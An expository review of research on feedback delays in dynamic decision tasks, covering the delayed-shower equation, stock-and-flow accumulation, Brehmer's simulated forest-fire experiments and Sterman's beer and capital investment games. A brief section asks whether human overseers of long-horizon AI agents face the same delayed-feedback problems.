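# Delayed consequences and misperceived feedback in dynamic decision tasks

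## Delays, accumulation and feedback in dynamic decision tasks

In a dynamic decision task, a person makes a series of linked decisions while the situation changes, both by itself and because of the person's earlier decisions. Examples include fighting a forest fire and keeping a warehouse stocked. Psychologists and management scientists have studied these tasks in the laboratory since the 1970s, mostly with computer simulations, and people often do badly at them. The psychologist Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, lists among the field's findings that people generally handle systems with long feedback delays poorly. People can have this difficulty even with simple systems, such as those in an ordinary bathroom.

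### A shower that warms late

A bather steps under cold water and turns up the hot tap. The water stays cold because the hot water still has to travel along the pipe, so the bather turns the tap further. When the hot water arrives, it is far too hot. The bather turns the tap down hard, feels no change, turns it down again, and some seconds later is standing under cold water.

The mathematician Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the situation into one line:

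dT(t)/dt = −k · T(t − d)

Here T is the gap between the water temperature and the temperature the bather wants, d is the delay in seconds, and k is the strength of the correction. The temperature changes in proportion to the gap the bather felt d seconds ago. Whether it settles or swings depends only on the product kd. If kd is below 1/e, about 0.37, the water settles at the right temperature without overshooting. If kd is between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, the temperature swings between too hot and too cold but the swings die away, while above π/2 they persist.

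Suppose the delay is ten seconds. If a bather corrects by 0.03 degrees per second for each degree of error, kd (the correction rate times the delay) is 0.3, and the water reaches the right temperature smoothly. At 0.1 degrees per second, kd is 1, and the water runs hot and cold before it settles. At 0.2, kd is 2, and the bather is never comfortable. A longer delay calls for a gentler correction, but a long wait without any result tempts people to turn the tap further.

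Substituting a steady swing, T = cos(ωt), into the equation confirms the figure π/2. The swing is a solution when ω = k and ωd = π/2, which makes the delay a quarter of a cycle. With a ten-second delay, the cycle lasts forty seconds, and the strongest cooling arrives as the water passes through the right temperature on its way down.

In 1991, the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his colleague Allard listed four features of a dynamic task, which Brehmer and Elg repeat in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*. The task requires a series of decisions, as when the bather turns the tap several times. The decisions depend on one another, since each turn adds to an earlier one or undoes it. The state of the task changes both on its own, as when someone runs the kitchen tap, and through the decision maker's actions. Finally, the person has to decide in real time, when the situation requires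 it rather than when they feel ready, as the bather must because they cannot stop the water to think.

Researchers apply the real-time condition less strictly than the others. In their review of 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997, *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, Hsiao and Richardson attribute three defining characteristics to the psychologist Ward Edwards and treat real time as a later addition. Researchers also count some well-known experiments as dynamic even though they advance one simulated week at a time.

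Gonzalez distinguishes structural complexity, which grows with the number of elements in a task, from dynamic complexity, which comes from how choices and their effects are related over time, including the lags between them. A task with very few elements, such as adjusting a shower, can still have a great deal of dynamic complexity.

### Two senses of feedback

In everyday speech, feedback is information about how a decision turned out. Researchers call this outcome feedback, and the bather gets it by feeling the water. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, an MIT study of simulated inventory management, Sterman (1987) argues that feedback also includes changes in "the conditions of choice" that a person's own past actions cause, directly or indirectly. In his example, a firm decides to produce more, and the extra output lowers the price of its goods, makes labor and materials scarcer, and may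 provoke competitors. The firm then has to make its next production decision under these changed conditions. For the bather, the corresponding change is the hot water already on its way through the pipe.

Either kind of feedback can occur without the other. Someone who guesses coin tosses and hears the result each time has perfect outcome feedback, but no guess affects the next toss. A firm that doubles its output changes its market even if it never looks at a sales report. More outcome feedback will not help people learn much if they attribute results to the outside world when those results come largely from their own earlier decisions. Sterman calls such errors "misperceptions of feedback", a category that also includes overlooking delays and forgetting actions already under way.

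Engineers speak of a feedback loop when an action changes the conditions and the changed conditions shape the next action. A negative loop counteracts a departure from some level, as the bather's corrections are meant to do. A positive loop enlarges the departure, as when a bigger fire spreads faster. The terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is good or bad. A positive loop can turn a small mistake into a large one before anybody notices.

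### Stocks, flows and the supply line

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bathtub, money in an account or goods in a warehouse. Flows are the rates that fill or drain it. In Sterman's notation, with A for the rate of acquisition and L for the rate of loss, the stock S at time t is

S(t) = S(0) + ∫ (A − L) dt

A manager who wants to change the level of a stock can only change its flows and wait. The arithmetic is simple, but people easily miss that a stock can keep rising after its inflow is cut. If a tub takes in 10 liters a minute and loses 8, the level rises by 2 liters a minute. Cutting the inflow to 9 only slows the rise. The level starts to fall when the inflow drops below 8.

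The supply line consists of actions already taken whose effects have not yet arrived: goods ordered but not received, or the hot water in the pipe. It is itself a stock, filled by new orders O and drained by deliveries:

SL(t) = SL(0) + ∫ (O − A) dt

Sterman gives the example of a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier that needs six weeks to deliver. To keep receiving 1,000 a week, the retailer must always have 6,000 widgets on order. If the delivery time doubles, the quantity on order must double too.

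Another pair of Sterman's examples shows what goes wrong when people ignore the supply line, the actions they have taken whose effects are still to come. Someone hammering a nail can check whether the head still sticks out, strike if it does, and check again, because every blow takes effect at once. A diner who followed the same routine would order dinner, still be hungry when the waiter next came past, and order again, until the first plate arrived. Nobody does this in a restaurant, but plenty of people have burned a meal on an electric range because they turned off the burner and forgot the heat left in the coils. One plausible difference is that the diner remembers placing the order, while the cook can't see the remaining heat. Sterman draws no general rule about whether people attend to the supply line, and treats it as an empirical question to be settled for each situation.

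### Three delays that look alike

Brehmer and Elg divide delay, the wait between acting and finding out the result, into three kinds. Dead time is the time between a decision and the start of the system's response. The time constant is the time an action needs to take effect once the response has begun. (Control engineers use the term more narrowly, for the time a gradual response takes to complete about 63 percent of its total change.) Information delay is the time between an effect and when the decision maker learns of it.

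In the shower, the time the water takes to travel along the pipe is dead time. If the hot water then has to warm cold metal, so that the temperature rises gradually over half a minute, the time constant describes that rise. If a parent works the tap from outside the cubicle and the child is slow to call out "too hot", there is also an information delay.

The person at the tap can't tell a delay in the pipe from a delay in reporting, because they experience only the total wait between acting and learning the result. Budd's equation doesn't distinguish the two either, since it uses only the total delay, d. Six seconds in the pipe plus four seconds of slow reporting gives d = 10, as does any other split of the ten seconds, so the equation produces identical swings.

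But what happens during the wait depends on the type of delay, and so does the sensible response. If a fire chief has just ordered out the crews and the wait is dead time, no crew is moving yet and the fire is growing unchecked. The chief should have decided earlier, and should now remember the order already given instead of repeating it. Faster reports from the scene would not shorten the wait.

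If the delay comes from the time constant, the fire spreads while the crews travel, so the chief has to send enough crews for the fire as it will be when they arrive. In the simulated forest in *Achieving what cannot be done* (Brehmer and Nahlinder, 2004), a single unit could put out a fire close to the base, but a fire five or six squares away took four units because it had spread to four squares before they could reach it. A very remote fire, however, may burn itself out before anyone arrives.

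When information is delayed, the fire may already be out while the latest report still describes it as burning. Sending more crews would then be a waste. The chief needs either a faster messenger or the age of the report, which can be used to estimate the current situation.

Brehmer and Elg point out that people need additional information about the task to tell the delays apart. A time stamp on each report would reveal an information delay, and seeing the crews move would reveal the time constant. Participants in Brehmer's earlier fire experiments coped better with time constants than with dead time or late reports. Brehmer and Nahlinder suggest that this may be because participants could watch the units travel but had to infer the other two delays.

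### Which action did it?

Delays also mix the effects of different actions, which makes it hard to work out which of many earlier actions produced an outcome. Working this out is called credit assignment.

A shop normally sells 100 items a week. In week 1, the owner places an advertisement in a magazine that readers will receive in week 3. In week 2, the owner hands out coupons that are valid only in week 3. The shop sells 130 items in week 3. Each effect lasts one week, so the extra 30 sales are the sum of the advertisement's effect and the coupons' effect. Many pairs of numbers add up to 30, so the owner can't tell from this total how much each contributed.

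| Explanation | Effect of advertisement | Effect of coupons | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the advertisement worked | +30 | 0 | Advertise, drop the coupons |
| Only the coupons worked | 0 | +30 | Drop the advertisement |
| Both worked equally | +15 | +15 | Compare their costs |
| The coupons put buyers off | +40 | −10 | Advertise, never offer coupons |

To separate the two effects, the owner has to vary one action without the other. Repeating both measures with the same timing and again selling 130 items would only give the same equation a second time. Suppose the owner places the advertisement alone in week 4 and sells 120 items in week 6. If nothing else has changed, the advertisement adds 20 sales and the coupons add 10.

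This test still depends on knowing the delay. Even with a sound experiment and accurate records, an owner who believes that advertisements work within a week will look in the wrong week. The owner will find the usual 100 sales in week 5, conclude that advertising is useless and credit the coupons with all 30.

Real cases are usually harder, because some causes are ones the decision maker does not control or even see. Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues (1994), in *To Shower or Not to Shower*, model two showers that share a limited supply of hot water. Neither bather is aware of the other, but each must react to a temperature that both affect. In the shop, a rival's closing for repairs would add a third unknown. Owners can also make their own evidence misleading. If they hand out coupons only when trade looks weak, the coupons will tend to coincide with bad weeks and may look harmful when they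 are not.

### Where the research came from

Gonzalez credits Edwards's 1962 paper with the idea that people often make choices in sequence, and that outside events or their own earlier decisions may change their alternatives. Until then, decision research had dealt mainly with single choices among options presented together.

A separate line of research began with Jay Forrester, an engineer who had worked on control systems for radar antennae and gun mounts before joining MIT's Sloan School of Management in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, adapted from a 1989 speech, Forrester recalls General Electric managers telling him that their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and then had to lay off half the staff a few years later. Fluctuating demand from business cycles was not an entirely convincing explanation. Forrester ruled columns in a notebook for inventories,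 employees and orders, applied the company's own hiring and inventory policies week by week, and found that employment could swing even if incoming orders stayed constant. The shower example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. He called the approach system dynamics, and Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, considers his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) the founding work of the field.

Buchner (1995) recounts in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* that psychologists became dissatisfied with puzzles such as chess and the Tower of Hanoi, which seemed too simple, too transparent and too static to represent political or economic problems. Computers allowed them to build microworlds, which are simulations of dynamic tasks used for experiments or training. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues went furthest toward realism. Their participants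 governed a simulated small town called Lohhausen, with more than 2,000 interconnected variables, over eight two-hour sessions, and had no clearer goal than to make sure that it prospered. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent used a much simpler task, a city transport system built on two linear equations. His participants learned to control it satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked.

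The choice between the two styles affects how much a result can prove. Buchner objects that the realistic scenarios are mathematically intractable and that their properties are largely unknown. Researchers who don't know what good play in Lohhausen would achieve can't easily judge how far the unsuccessful mayors fell short of it. Brehmer's fire simulations and the ordering games that grew out of Forrester's work lie between the two styles. They have delays and feedback, but are simple enough for researchers to vary one delay at a time or to compare participants' results with those of a simple benchmark rule run on a computer.

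### Overseers of AI agents

Some overseers, the people who approve, rate or correct what an AI system does, now have to judge work whose consequences arrive late and mixed together. This happens with long-horizon agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, some of whose effects appear only after the overseer has judged the work. An overseer might approve a software change in March and see a failure in June, after approving dozens of other changes, and the earlier approvals may have influenced what the agent did later. Do overseers make the same mistakes as participants who managed simulated fires and inventories, and would the aids that helped those participants help overseers too? An answer has to distinguish what researchers have measured with overseers of AI from what they can only infer from the older experiments.

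## Brehmer's forest-fire experiments on three kinds of delay

In some industrial plants, an operator may wait hours to see the effect of a control action. *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* (Brehmer, 1989) argues that people can control such plants only to the extent that they find strategies for coping with the delay. Brehmer studied the problem with simulated forest fires, in which the delays last seconds or minutes and the experimenter can adjust them.

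### How the simulation works

Brehmer designed the microworld NEWFIRE with Leif Løvborg. In the version that Brehmer and Nahlinder used, the participant plays a fire chief and sees a map of 18 by 18 squares, all forest except for a base near the middle. A square turns red when it catches fire and black when the fire there is out. The instructions explain that a spotter plane reports the position of every fire accurately and at once. The chief has eight fire-fighting units and moves each one by clicking on it and then on its destination.

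The simulation runs on a clock, whether or not the chief acts. At each tick the screen updates and a moving unit advances one square. When the unit arrives, it spends one tick mobilizing, fights the fire in its square, and then spends another tick demobilizing. It sends a message at each stage. The fire spreads downwind at a speed that depends on wind strength, according to a model based on studies of real forest fires. The round ends when the fire is out, or when the base or the whole forest has burned.

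Suppose a fire starts six squares from the nearest unit and a tick lasts 20 seconds. The unit needs six ticks to get there and one more to mobilize, so it starts work 140 seconds after setting off. The chief saw one red square when giving the order, but four squares are burning by the time the unit arrives. A second unit in the same square does not put the fire out any faster, so the chief has to send four units to four different squares, at least three of which are still green when the order goes out.

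A chief who sends only enough units for the fire on the screen will send one. That unit will put out one square while the fire spreads from the others, and any reinforcements will have to travel just as far to reach a bigger fire.

### Delays that participants could not see

In Brehmer's experiments of 1989 and 1995, participants soon learned to send many units as fast as they could, which Brehmer and Nahlinder call responding "rapidly and massively". This was enough to handle the time constants, but participants still struggled with dead time and late reports.

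Participants may have mistaken old reports for current ones, but that was not the whole problem, because Brehmer found in 1995 that telling participants about the delays beforehand did not improve their performance, as Hsiao and Richardson note in their review. A chief who knows that a report is two minutes old still has to work out where the fire is now, while it keeps moving.

Heineken and colleagues got a similar result in 1992 with a simulated temperature control, as Funke (1995) describes in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*. Participants adjusted the temperature over 1,200 cycles and received feedback at once, after a short delay or after a long one. Half knew in advance which it would be. Control got worse as the delay grew, and knowing about the delay made no difference. But even the participants with the long delay eventually got the temperature under control. Funke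 concludes that delay may slow learning without preventing it.

A chief with stale information can also let the units decide for themselves, since a crew at the fire can see what is burning. Brehmer and Allard studied this kind of delegation in 1991. According to Hsiao and Richardson, participants did not delegate in the way the delays called for, and practice did not change how much they delegated. They also did not use the available information differently when there were delays. But units that decide for themselves lack an overview of the fire. When Brehmer and Svenmarck compared ways of organizing a group of firefighters in 1995, groups with a commander who had complete information did better than groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else, although the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected.

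The evidence on whether people slow down and think when there are delays is mixed. Participants took longer over their decisions when there were delays in an experiment Brehmer published in 1990, but not in the 1991 study. Time pressure may not be the main difficulty. In 1995 Brehmer compared a version of the fire task that ran on a clock with one that waited for the participant, and found no difference in performance. Hsiao and Richardson suspect that the delays had already made the task so hard that the clock could add little difficulty.

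Funke and Frensch (1995), in *Complex problem solving research in North America and Europe*, call the effects of moving from direct to delayed feedback "drastic". Hsiao and Richardson found one exception among the studies they reviewed, a 1978 experiment with a simulated economy in which delayed effects made no difference.

### One unit or four

Participants who sent many units at once may have learned how far a fire would spread before help arrived, or they may have sent all the units they had. Brehmer and Nahlinder tried to find out which by comparing fires that one unit could put out with fires that took four.

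In their first experiment, ten students each played 28 rounds. Eight rounds had a close fire, one or two squares from the nearest unit, and eight had a distant one, five or six squares away. The other twelve made the task less predictable. Five had a single fire at an intermediate distance, and in seven a second fire broke out 70 to 100 seconds after the first, which gave participants a reason to hold some units back.

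The students distinguished between close and distant fires, sending an average of 3.2 units to the close ones and 4.2 to the distant ones, but the close fires needed only about a third of the units they got. The distant fires required four units only if the units started from the base. Each fire broke out 40 seconds into the round, and by then the students had moved nearly all their units into the forest, so fewer than four might have been enough. All the close and distant test fires started on the diagonals of the map, and a single unit sent out early along the correct diagonal could have dealt with either kind.

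The head start did not save any forest in the distant fires. A chief who left every unit at the base and then sent the right four units to the right squares would have lost four squares. The students lost 5.7 on average. Brehmer and Nahlinder think the students probably sent enough units but to the wrong places. Brehmer had found in 1998 that participants had difficulty predicting how these fires would spread.

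In the second experiment, 40 students fought 20 fires each and could not move any unit until a fire had started. In the first ten seconds of a fire, they now sent as many units to close fires as to distant ones. With practice, the average rose from 1.6 units in the first five rounds to 2.5 in the last five. The last figure is exactly the average of one and four, so the students would have seemed perfectly calibrated to anyone who looked only at the overall average. The more successful students sent more units at the outset than the less successful ones, but they sent more to both kinds of fire and were no better at telling them apart.

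The ten-second count may understate what the students knew. In the first experiment, the researchers counted all the orders given after a fire began. Sending a unit takes two clicks, and in a later study with the same program the researchers allowed 2.5 seconds for each mouse command. If a command means a single click, sending four units takes 20 seconds, so a student who recognized a four-unit fire could not have sent all four units in ten seconds. But slow clicking can't explain why the close fires received so many units.

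Results in the second experiment were much worse, and Brehmer and Nahlinder attributed this to the ban on moving units early. But the two experiments also differed in other ways.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 40 |
| Moving units before the fire | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Length of a tick | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Running cost shown on screen | No | Yes |
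| Rounds with two fires | 25% | 35% |
| Rounds in which the base burned | 0.7% | 10.5% |

Brehmer and Nahlinder consider the faster clock an unlikely explanation, because in their experience a ten-second tick does not overtax anyone. They also argue that the first experiment should have been harder, since 43 percent of its rounds had two fires. But by their own description of the design, only seven of the 28 rounds (25 percent) did. The 43 percent figure matches the share of all twelve filler rounds, including the five with a single fire. Two-fire rounds were therefore more common in the second experiment, and the researchers suspect that such rounds explain why one of its two groups did worse than the other.

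They also report that students lost an average of 38 squares in the last five rounds of the second experiment (34 in their discussion), compared with 2 at the end of the first. Scoring explains part of this difference. In the second experiment, they counted a round in which the base burned as a loss of all 324 squares, but they left such rounds out of their analysis of the first. Since 84 of the second experiment's 800 rounds ended that way, those rounds alone would add about 34 squares to its overall average. The number of bases lost is a fairer comparison, and the difference is still large, with 2 lost in 280 rounds of the first experiment and 84 in 800 rounds of the second. Advance positioning plausibly explains much of it. To find out how much, researchers would have to randomly assign people to move early or to wait, and keep everything else the same.

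### Sixty fires with the answers shown

The students in these two experiments had to judge from the course of each fire whether they had sent the right number of units. Brehmer and Elg instead told their participants the right number. They stopped each fire as soon as the participant had given the first orders, reasoning that these orders largely decide what follows. If the right units go to the right squares, the chief has nothing more to do.

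The 46 participants, all students at Uppsala University, knew that every fire needed either one or two units, and the program limited them to sending two. When a participant chose the best units and destinations, the word "good" appeared. Otherwise, the participant had to watch the program play out the correct solution before moving on to the next fire. Participants trained on 60 fires and were then tested on 30 more without feedback. Half of the test fires needed one unit and half needed two.

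For one group, 80 percent of the training fires needed two units. For the other group, only 20 percent did. Brehmer and Elg expected participants to pick up on these frequencies and to rely on whichever answer had usually been right, a habit that the psychologist James Reason called frequency gambling. In the test, participants sent two units in the following shares of cases:

| Training | When the fire needed two units | When one unit was enough |
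|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-unit fires | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-unit fires | 73% | 16% |

Participants who had fully learned to allow for travel time and the spread of the fire would have scored 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second. If they had gone by frequency alone, the two columns would have been the same. Neither happened. Brehmer and Elg write in their abstract that the participants "did not learn the time constants", but this is too strong, and in their discussion they concede "some learning". In both groups, fires that needed two units were much more likely to get them. If both kinds of fire count equally, each group chose the right number between 70 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. (These figures cover only the number of units, not whether they went to the right squares.)

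Even after 60 training fires with corrections, the students were well short of mastery, although the task had only two possible answers. They did not measurably improve from one block of ten fires to the next, so whatever they learned, they learned very early.

Brehmer and Elg explain the remaining errors by a "better safe than sorry" rule. A chief who sends two units to a one-unit fire wastes a trip, but one who sends a single unit to a two-unit fire loses control of it. On this account, participants sent two when in doubt. The group trained mostly on two-unit fires fits this explanation well, since it sent two units to 73 percent of the test fires when only half needed them. The other group sent two units to 44 percent, which is slightly too few. Both groups faced the same test, so the difference between them must come partly from their training, even though Brehmer and Elg say their results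 do not support frequency gambling. Some real discrimination, some caution and some habit from training would together explain the table better than any one rule.

### What rough rules achieve

Brehmer and his colleagues conclude that people deal with time constants largely by avoiding the need to estimate them. If the units are already spread through the forest, most fires start fairly close to one, so the chief doesn't have to estimate how much a fire will grow during a long journey. Sending more units than seem necessary makes up for the fire's growth without any calculation. Cities use the first method when they place fire stations so that a crew can reach any building within a set number of minutes.

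On this view, people understand that a fire grows while help is on its way, but they can't quantify it. Brehmer and Nahlinder point out that the program never displays the delays as numbers, so participants have to estimate them from what they see. They also leave open the simpler possibility that the students could have learned the delays but saw no reason to, because they were putting out the fires anyway.

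Funke describes a 1992 experiment by Dörner and Pfeifer that suggests exact numbers may not matter much in this kind of task. Participants fought five fires in a version of Brehmer's simulation, either in quiet or with stressful white noise. Those who heard the noise were more likely to send the wrong amount of help and to react to events instead of anticipating them, but they succeeded and failed about as often as the others.

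Sending too many units can even be the right decision. Let c be the cost of sending one more unit, L the extra damage if the fire escapes for lack of it, and p the probability that the unit will turn out to be needed. Sending it pays if

pL > c, or p > c/L.

If an escaped fire would cost twenty times as much as sending an extra unit, the chief should send the unit whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 5 percent. In the second experiment of Brehmer and Nahlinder, a moving unit cost 2 money units per tick, and a unit watching a square with no fire cost 1. A surplus unit that traveled two squares and watched for three ticks would cost 7. That is a low price for protecting the base, so some of the apparent overreaction to close fires may have been sensible.

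When units are scarce, c also has to include whatever a second fire burns while the crew is busy at the first. A chief who sends everything to every fire will do well until two break out close together. Positioning units in advance only shortens the journey and doesn't make reports arrive sooner.

These three experiments involved 96 paid students, only ten of them in the experiment that allowed advance positioning, and none spent more than about four hours on the task. The experiments show that novices readily adopt such rules, but provide little evidence about whether novices would learn the delays over weeks of practice or whether professional firefighters already know them.

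The success of these rules also depends on the fact that putting out a fire can't be overdone. Surplus crews cost money but don't create the opposite problem. Someone who handled the hot tap of a slow shower the way Brehmer's students handled their fires would get scalded. A shopkeeper who responded to every shortage with a massive order would avoid running out for a while but could end up with a warehouse full of unsold goods.

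## The beer game and the capital investment game

MIT developed the beer game, a role-playing exercise, to teach management students about economic dynamics. Players usually end up with far more stock than they can sell. Thousands of people had played the game by the late 1980s, from high school students to chief executives. Sterman turned it into an experiment, described it in the 1987 MIT study and published the results in a journal in 1989.

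### Four firms and one change in demand

In the beer game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Pennies on a board stand for cases of beer. Each week, a player receives a delivery, fills the incoming order as far as the stock allows, and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory decides how much to brew instead. Orders and deliveries both take time to arrive, so the first three firms wait at least four weeks for what they order, and longer if their supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks.

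Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case in backlog, meaning a case it owes its customer but can't yet deliver. The four players try to minimize their combined costs, but they aren't allowed to talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what consumers buy. The other players see the orders from the firm below them, a week late.

Every firm starts with 12 cases in stock. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from week 5 until the end, and this increase is the only disturbance to the system. Players expected the game to last 50 weeks, but the game leader stopped it after about 36 so that nobody would run down their stocks as the end approached.

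Sterman collected the records of 48 games, which the players had kept by hand, and discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. That left 11 games with 44 players, a mix of MIT students and business executives. Players tended to do slightly worse in the discarded games, so the sample overstates a little how well people played.

The average team ran up costs of $2,028. As a benchmark, Sterman simulated all four positions using one simple ordering rule and only the information that players had. The simulated team's costs were $204, about a tenth as much. The true optimum was too hard to calculate, so even lower costs may be possible. However, Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing many of them on this particular pattern of demand, and the players had no such chance to practice.

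All the games went wrong in much the same way. The retailer's stock ran down first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stocks fell, backlogs built up, and then the beer arrived in quantities that nobody needed. The whole swing took 21 weeks on average, and it grew on its way up the chain:

| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
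|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Deepest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

Customers raised their purchases by 4 cases a week, and factories raised their orders by 28. Supply chain researchers call this growth in order variability from shop to factory the bullwhip effect.

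### The ordering rule

To find out how players decided, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

O = max(0, L + a(S′ − S − b·SL))

- O is the number of cases the player orders this week. The "max" is there because nobody can order less than zero.
- L is the number of cases the player expects to lose from stock, which means the orders expected from the customer.
- S is the stock on hand, minus any backlog.
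- SL is the supply line, here the cases on order.
- S′ is the player's target. It combines the desired stock with as much of the desired supply line as the player takes into account.
- a is the share of the gap between target and actual that the player tries to close each week.
- b is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account.

A player orders enough beer to replace what they expect the customer to take, plus more if there is too little beer or less if there is too much. The parameter b is the weight the player gives to beer that is on order but hasn't arrived, where 1 means it counts as much as beer in the storeroom and 0 means the player ignores it.

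Sterman claims only that the orders look as if they came from such a rule, not that players did this arithmetic at the table. On average, the fitted rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in orders. The average value of a was 0.26, so players tried to close about a quarter of the gap each week. The average b was 0.34, so a player with 12 cases on order reacted as though there were about 4. Only five players took more than two-thirds of the supply line into account.

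The problem here is poor settings, since the rule itself can work very well. The benchmark that cost $204 used the same formula with a = 1 and b = 1. People might fall back on something like this rule because they need to know only their own stock, their orders and their customer's demand, and because ordering too much or too little one week creates a gap that prompts them to correct it later.

### Ten weeks with and without the supply line

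A simplified case with a single firm shows how the overshoot arises. The assumptions are these:

- Customers have been buying 4 cases a week. From week 1 on they buy 8, and the manager knows at once that this will last, so L = 8 throughout.
- An order arrives three weeks after the manager places it. Each week, the delivery comes in first, then the manager ships 8 cases, counts the stock and places a new order.
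- The firm starts with 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases are due in each of the first three weeks.
- The manager wants 12 cases in stock and tries to close the whole gap every week, so a = 1.

If the manager ignores the supply line (b = 0), the target S′ is 12. A manager who counts the supply line (b = 1) also needs a target for the beer on order. Two earlier orders are still outstanding when the manager counts stock, so steady deliveries of 8 cases require 16 on order, and S′ is 12 + 16 = 28.

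In week 1, both managers receive 4 cases, ship 8 and have 8 left, with another 8 on order. The first manager orders 8 + (12 − 8) = 12. The second orders 8 + (28 − 8 − 8) = 20.

| Week | Stock (b = 0) | Already on order | New order | Stock (b = 1) | Already on order | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 28 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 8 |
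| 4 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 |

In week 3, both managers have empty storerooms and 28 cases on the way. The one who counts the supply line sees that enough beer is coming and orders 8 cases, while the other looks only at the empty storeroom and orders 20.

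By then, the first manager has ordered the same missing beer several times. The 4 cases that were short in week 1 are part of the shortfalls of 8 in week 2 and 12 in week 3, and each week the manager orders the full shortfall again. Sterman's hungry diner makes the same mistake. In week 5 the stock is on target, but 36 more cases are on their way. The stock climbs to 32, and the manager stops ordering for four weeks, which causes the next shortage. If the table went on, it would show a backlog of 4 cases in week 13 and a stock of 40 a few weeks later.

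Ignoring the supply line does much less harm when a manager is patient. With b = 0 and a = 0.25, the stock in this example would never rise above 14 cases. The players' average a was close to 0.25, so a firm on its own might have handled the change in demand fairly smoothly. But in the beer game, each firm's excess orders become demand on its supplier, and when a supplier runs out of stock, deliveries take longer.

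Two factories in Sterman's sample come close to the extremes. The player running the Grizzly team's factory had an estimated b of 0 and an a of 0.65. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The player running the Suds factory had a b of about 1 and an a of 0.35, and faced a distributor whose orders varied more, rising as high as 50. This player raised orders by less than the distributor had, and began to cut them before the factory's backlog peaked, because enough beer was already in production.

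### What players blamed

In discussions after each game, most players were frustrated, and many described themselves as being at the mercy of outside forces. Sterman then asked them to sketch customer demand, which only the retailers had seen. Most players drew a wave in which demand rose from 4 cases to a peak of between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. When they saw the real figures, many were shocked and some refused to believe them. Few players suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

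The players had some grounds for this belief, since the person running the factory saw orders surge and then stop. But the distributor had ordered more partly because the factory had failed to deliver, and stopped ordering when the late deliveries all arrived. The factory player mistook a delayed and enlarged effect of the team's decisions, including their own, for a change in consumer demand for beer.

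This mistake affects learning because it determines what people try to improve. When asked how they could do better, many players called for better forecasts of customer demand. But both managers in the example above had a perfect forecast, and one still ended up with 32 cases in stock. A player who works on forecasting leaves a and b unchanged, has another bad game, and can again blame customer demand. Sterman inferred this obstacle to learning from what people said after playing, and did not test it by following the same players over several games.

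People do learn to allow for a supply line when conditions are good. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) gives the example of inexperienced drinkers, who often drink too much because they don't allow for drinks that haven't taken effect yet. Most of them learn, because the effects follow within hours, have a fairly obvious cause and are hard to forget. A factory player doesn't get feedback this quick, clear or memorable.

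### One player who could see everything

Players in the beer game could blame poor results on several difficulties. They can't see most of the system, they work under time pressure, and they depend on three other people who may be playing badly. The second article reports an experiment without these difficulties.

In the capital investment game, one person manages the entire industry that produces capital goods, such as machines and factories, for a simulated economy. Orders come from the makers of consumer goods and from the industry itself, which needs machines to make machines. In each of 36 two-year periods, the player decides only how much new capital to order for the industry. The new capital arrives after a delay, and 10 percent of the existing capital wears out each period. The score is the average gap between the production customers want and what the industry can produce, so a lower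 score is better, and too much capacity is as bad as too little.

The screen showed every quantity in the system, including the supply line. Before each decision, players could call up a graph of the whole history and take as much time as they liked. Only the future orders from consumer goods makers were unknown to them. Those orders rose from 450 units to 500 in the third period and stayed there.

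The 49 players included MIT students of management and engineering, professional economists, and several company presidents. The best possible score was 19, and a perfect player would have rebalanced the system five periods after the change. The average score was 591, or 31 times the optimum. Excluding one extremely high score, the average was 432, about 23 times the optimum. The best player scored 78, and only four players rebalanced the system at all.

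A typical player responded to the extra 50 units of demand by ordering 150 units of capital. Those orders went to the player's own industry, which was already short of capacity, so the backlog grew and the player ordered more. By the tenth year the player was ordering 500 units a period. Then the capacity arrived, the backlog disappeared, and the industry could produce more than 1,600 units, about three times demand. The player ordered nothing for years while the excess wore out, but let capacity fall too far and set off a second boom.

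The second boom is odd, because by then the players had seen consumer goods makers order the same 500 units for decades of simulated time. Sterman's explanation is that they were aiming at the wrong target. Capacity K has to cover the 500 units for consumer goods makers plus the industry's own replacements, which are a tenth of K:

K = 500 + 0.1K, so K ≈ 556.

When a player orders nothing, total demand is only 500, so 500 looks like the right capacity. One player let capacity drop to 570 and then ordered 60 units to replace what was wearing out. The order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, causing the next shortage, which the player had been trying to prevent.

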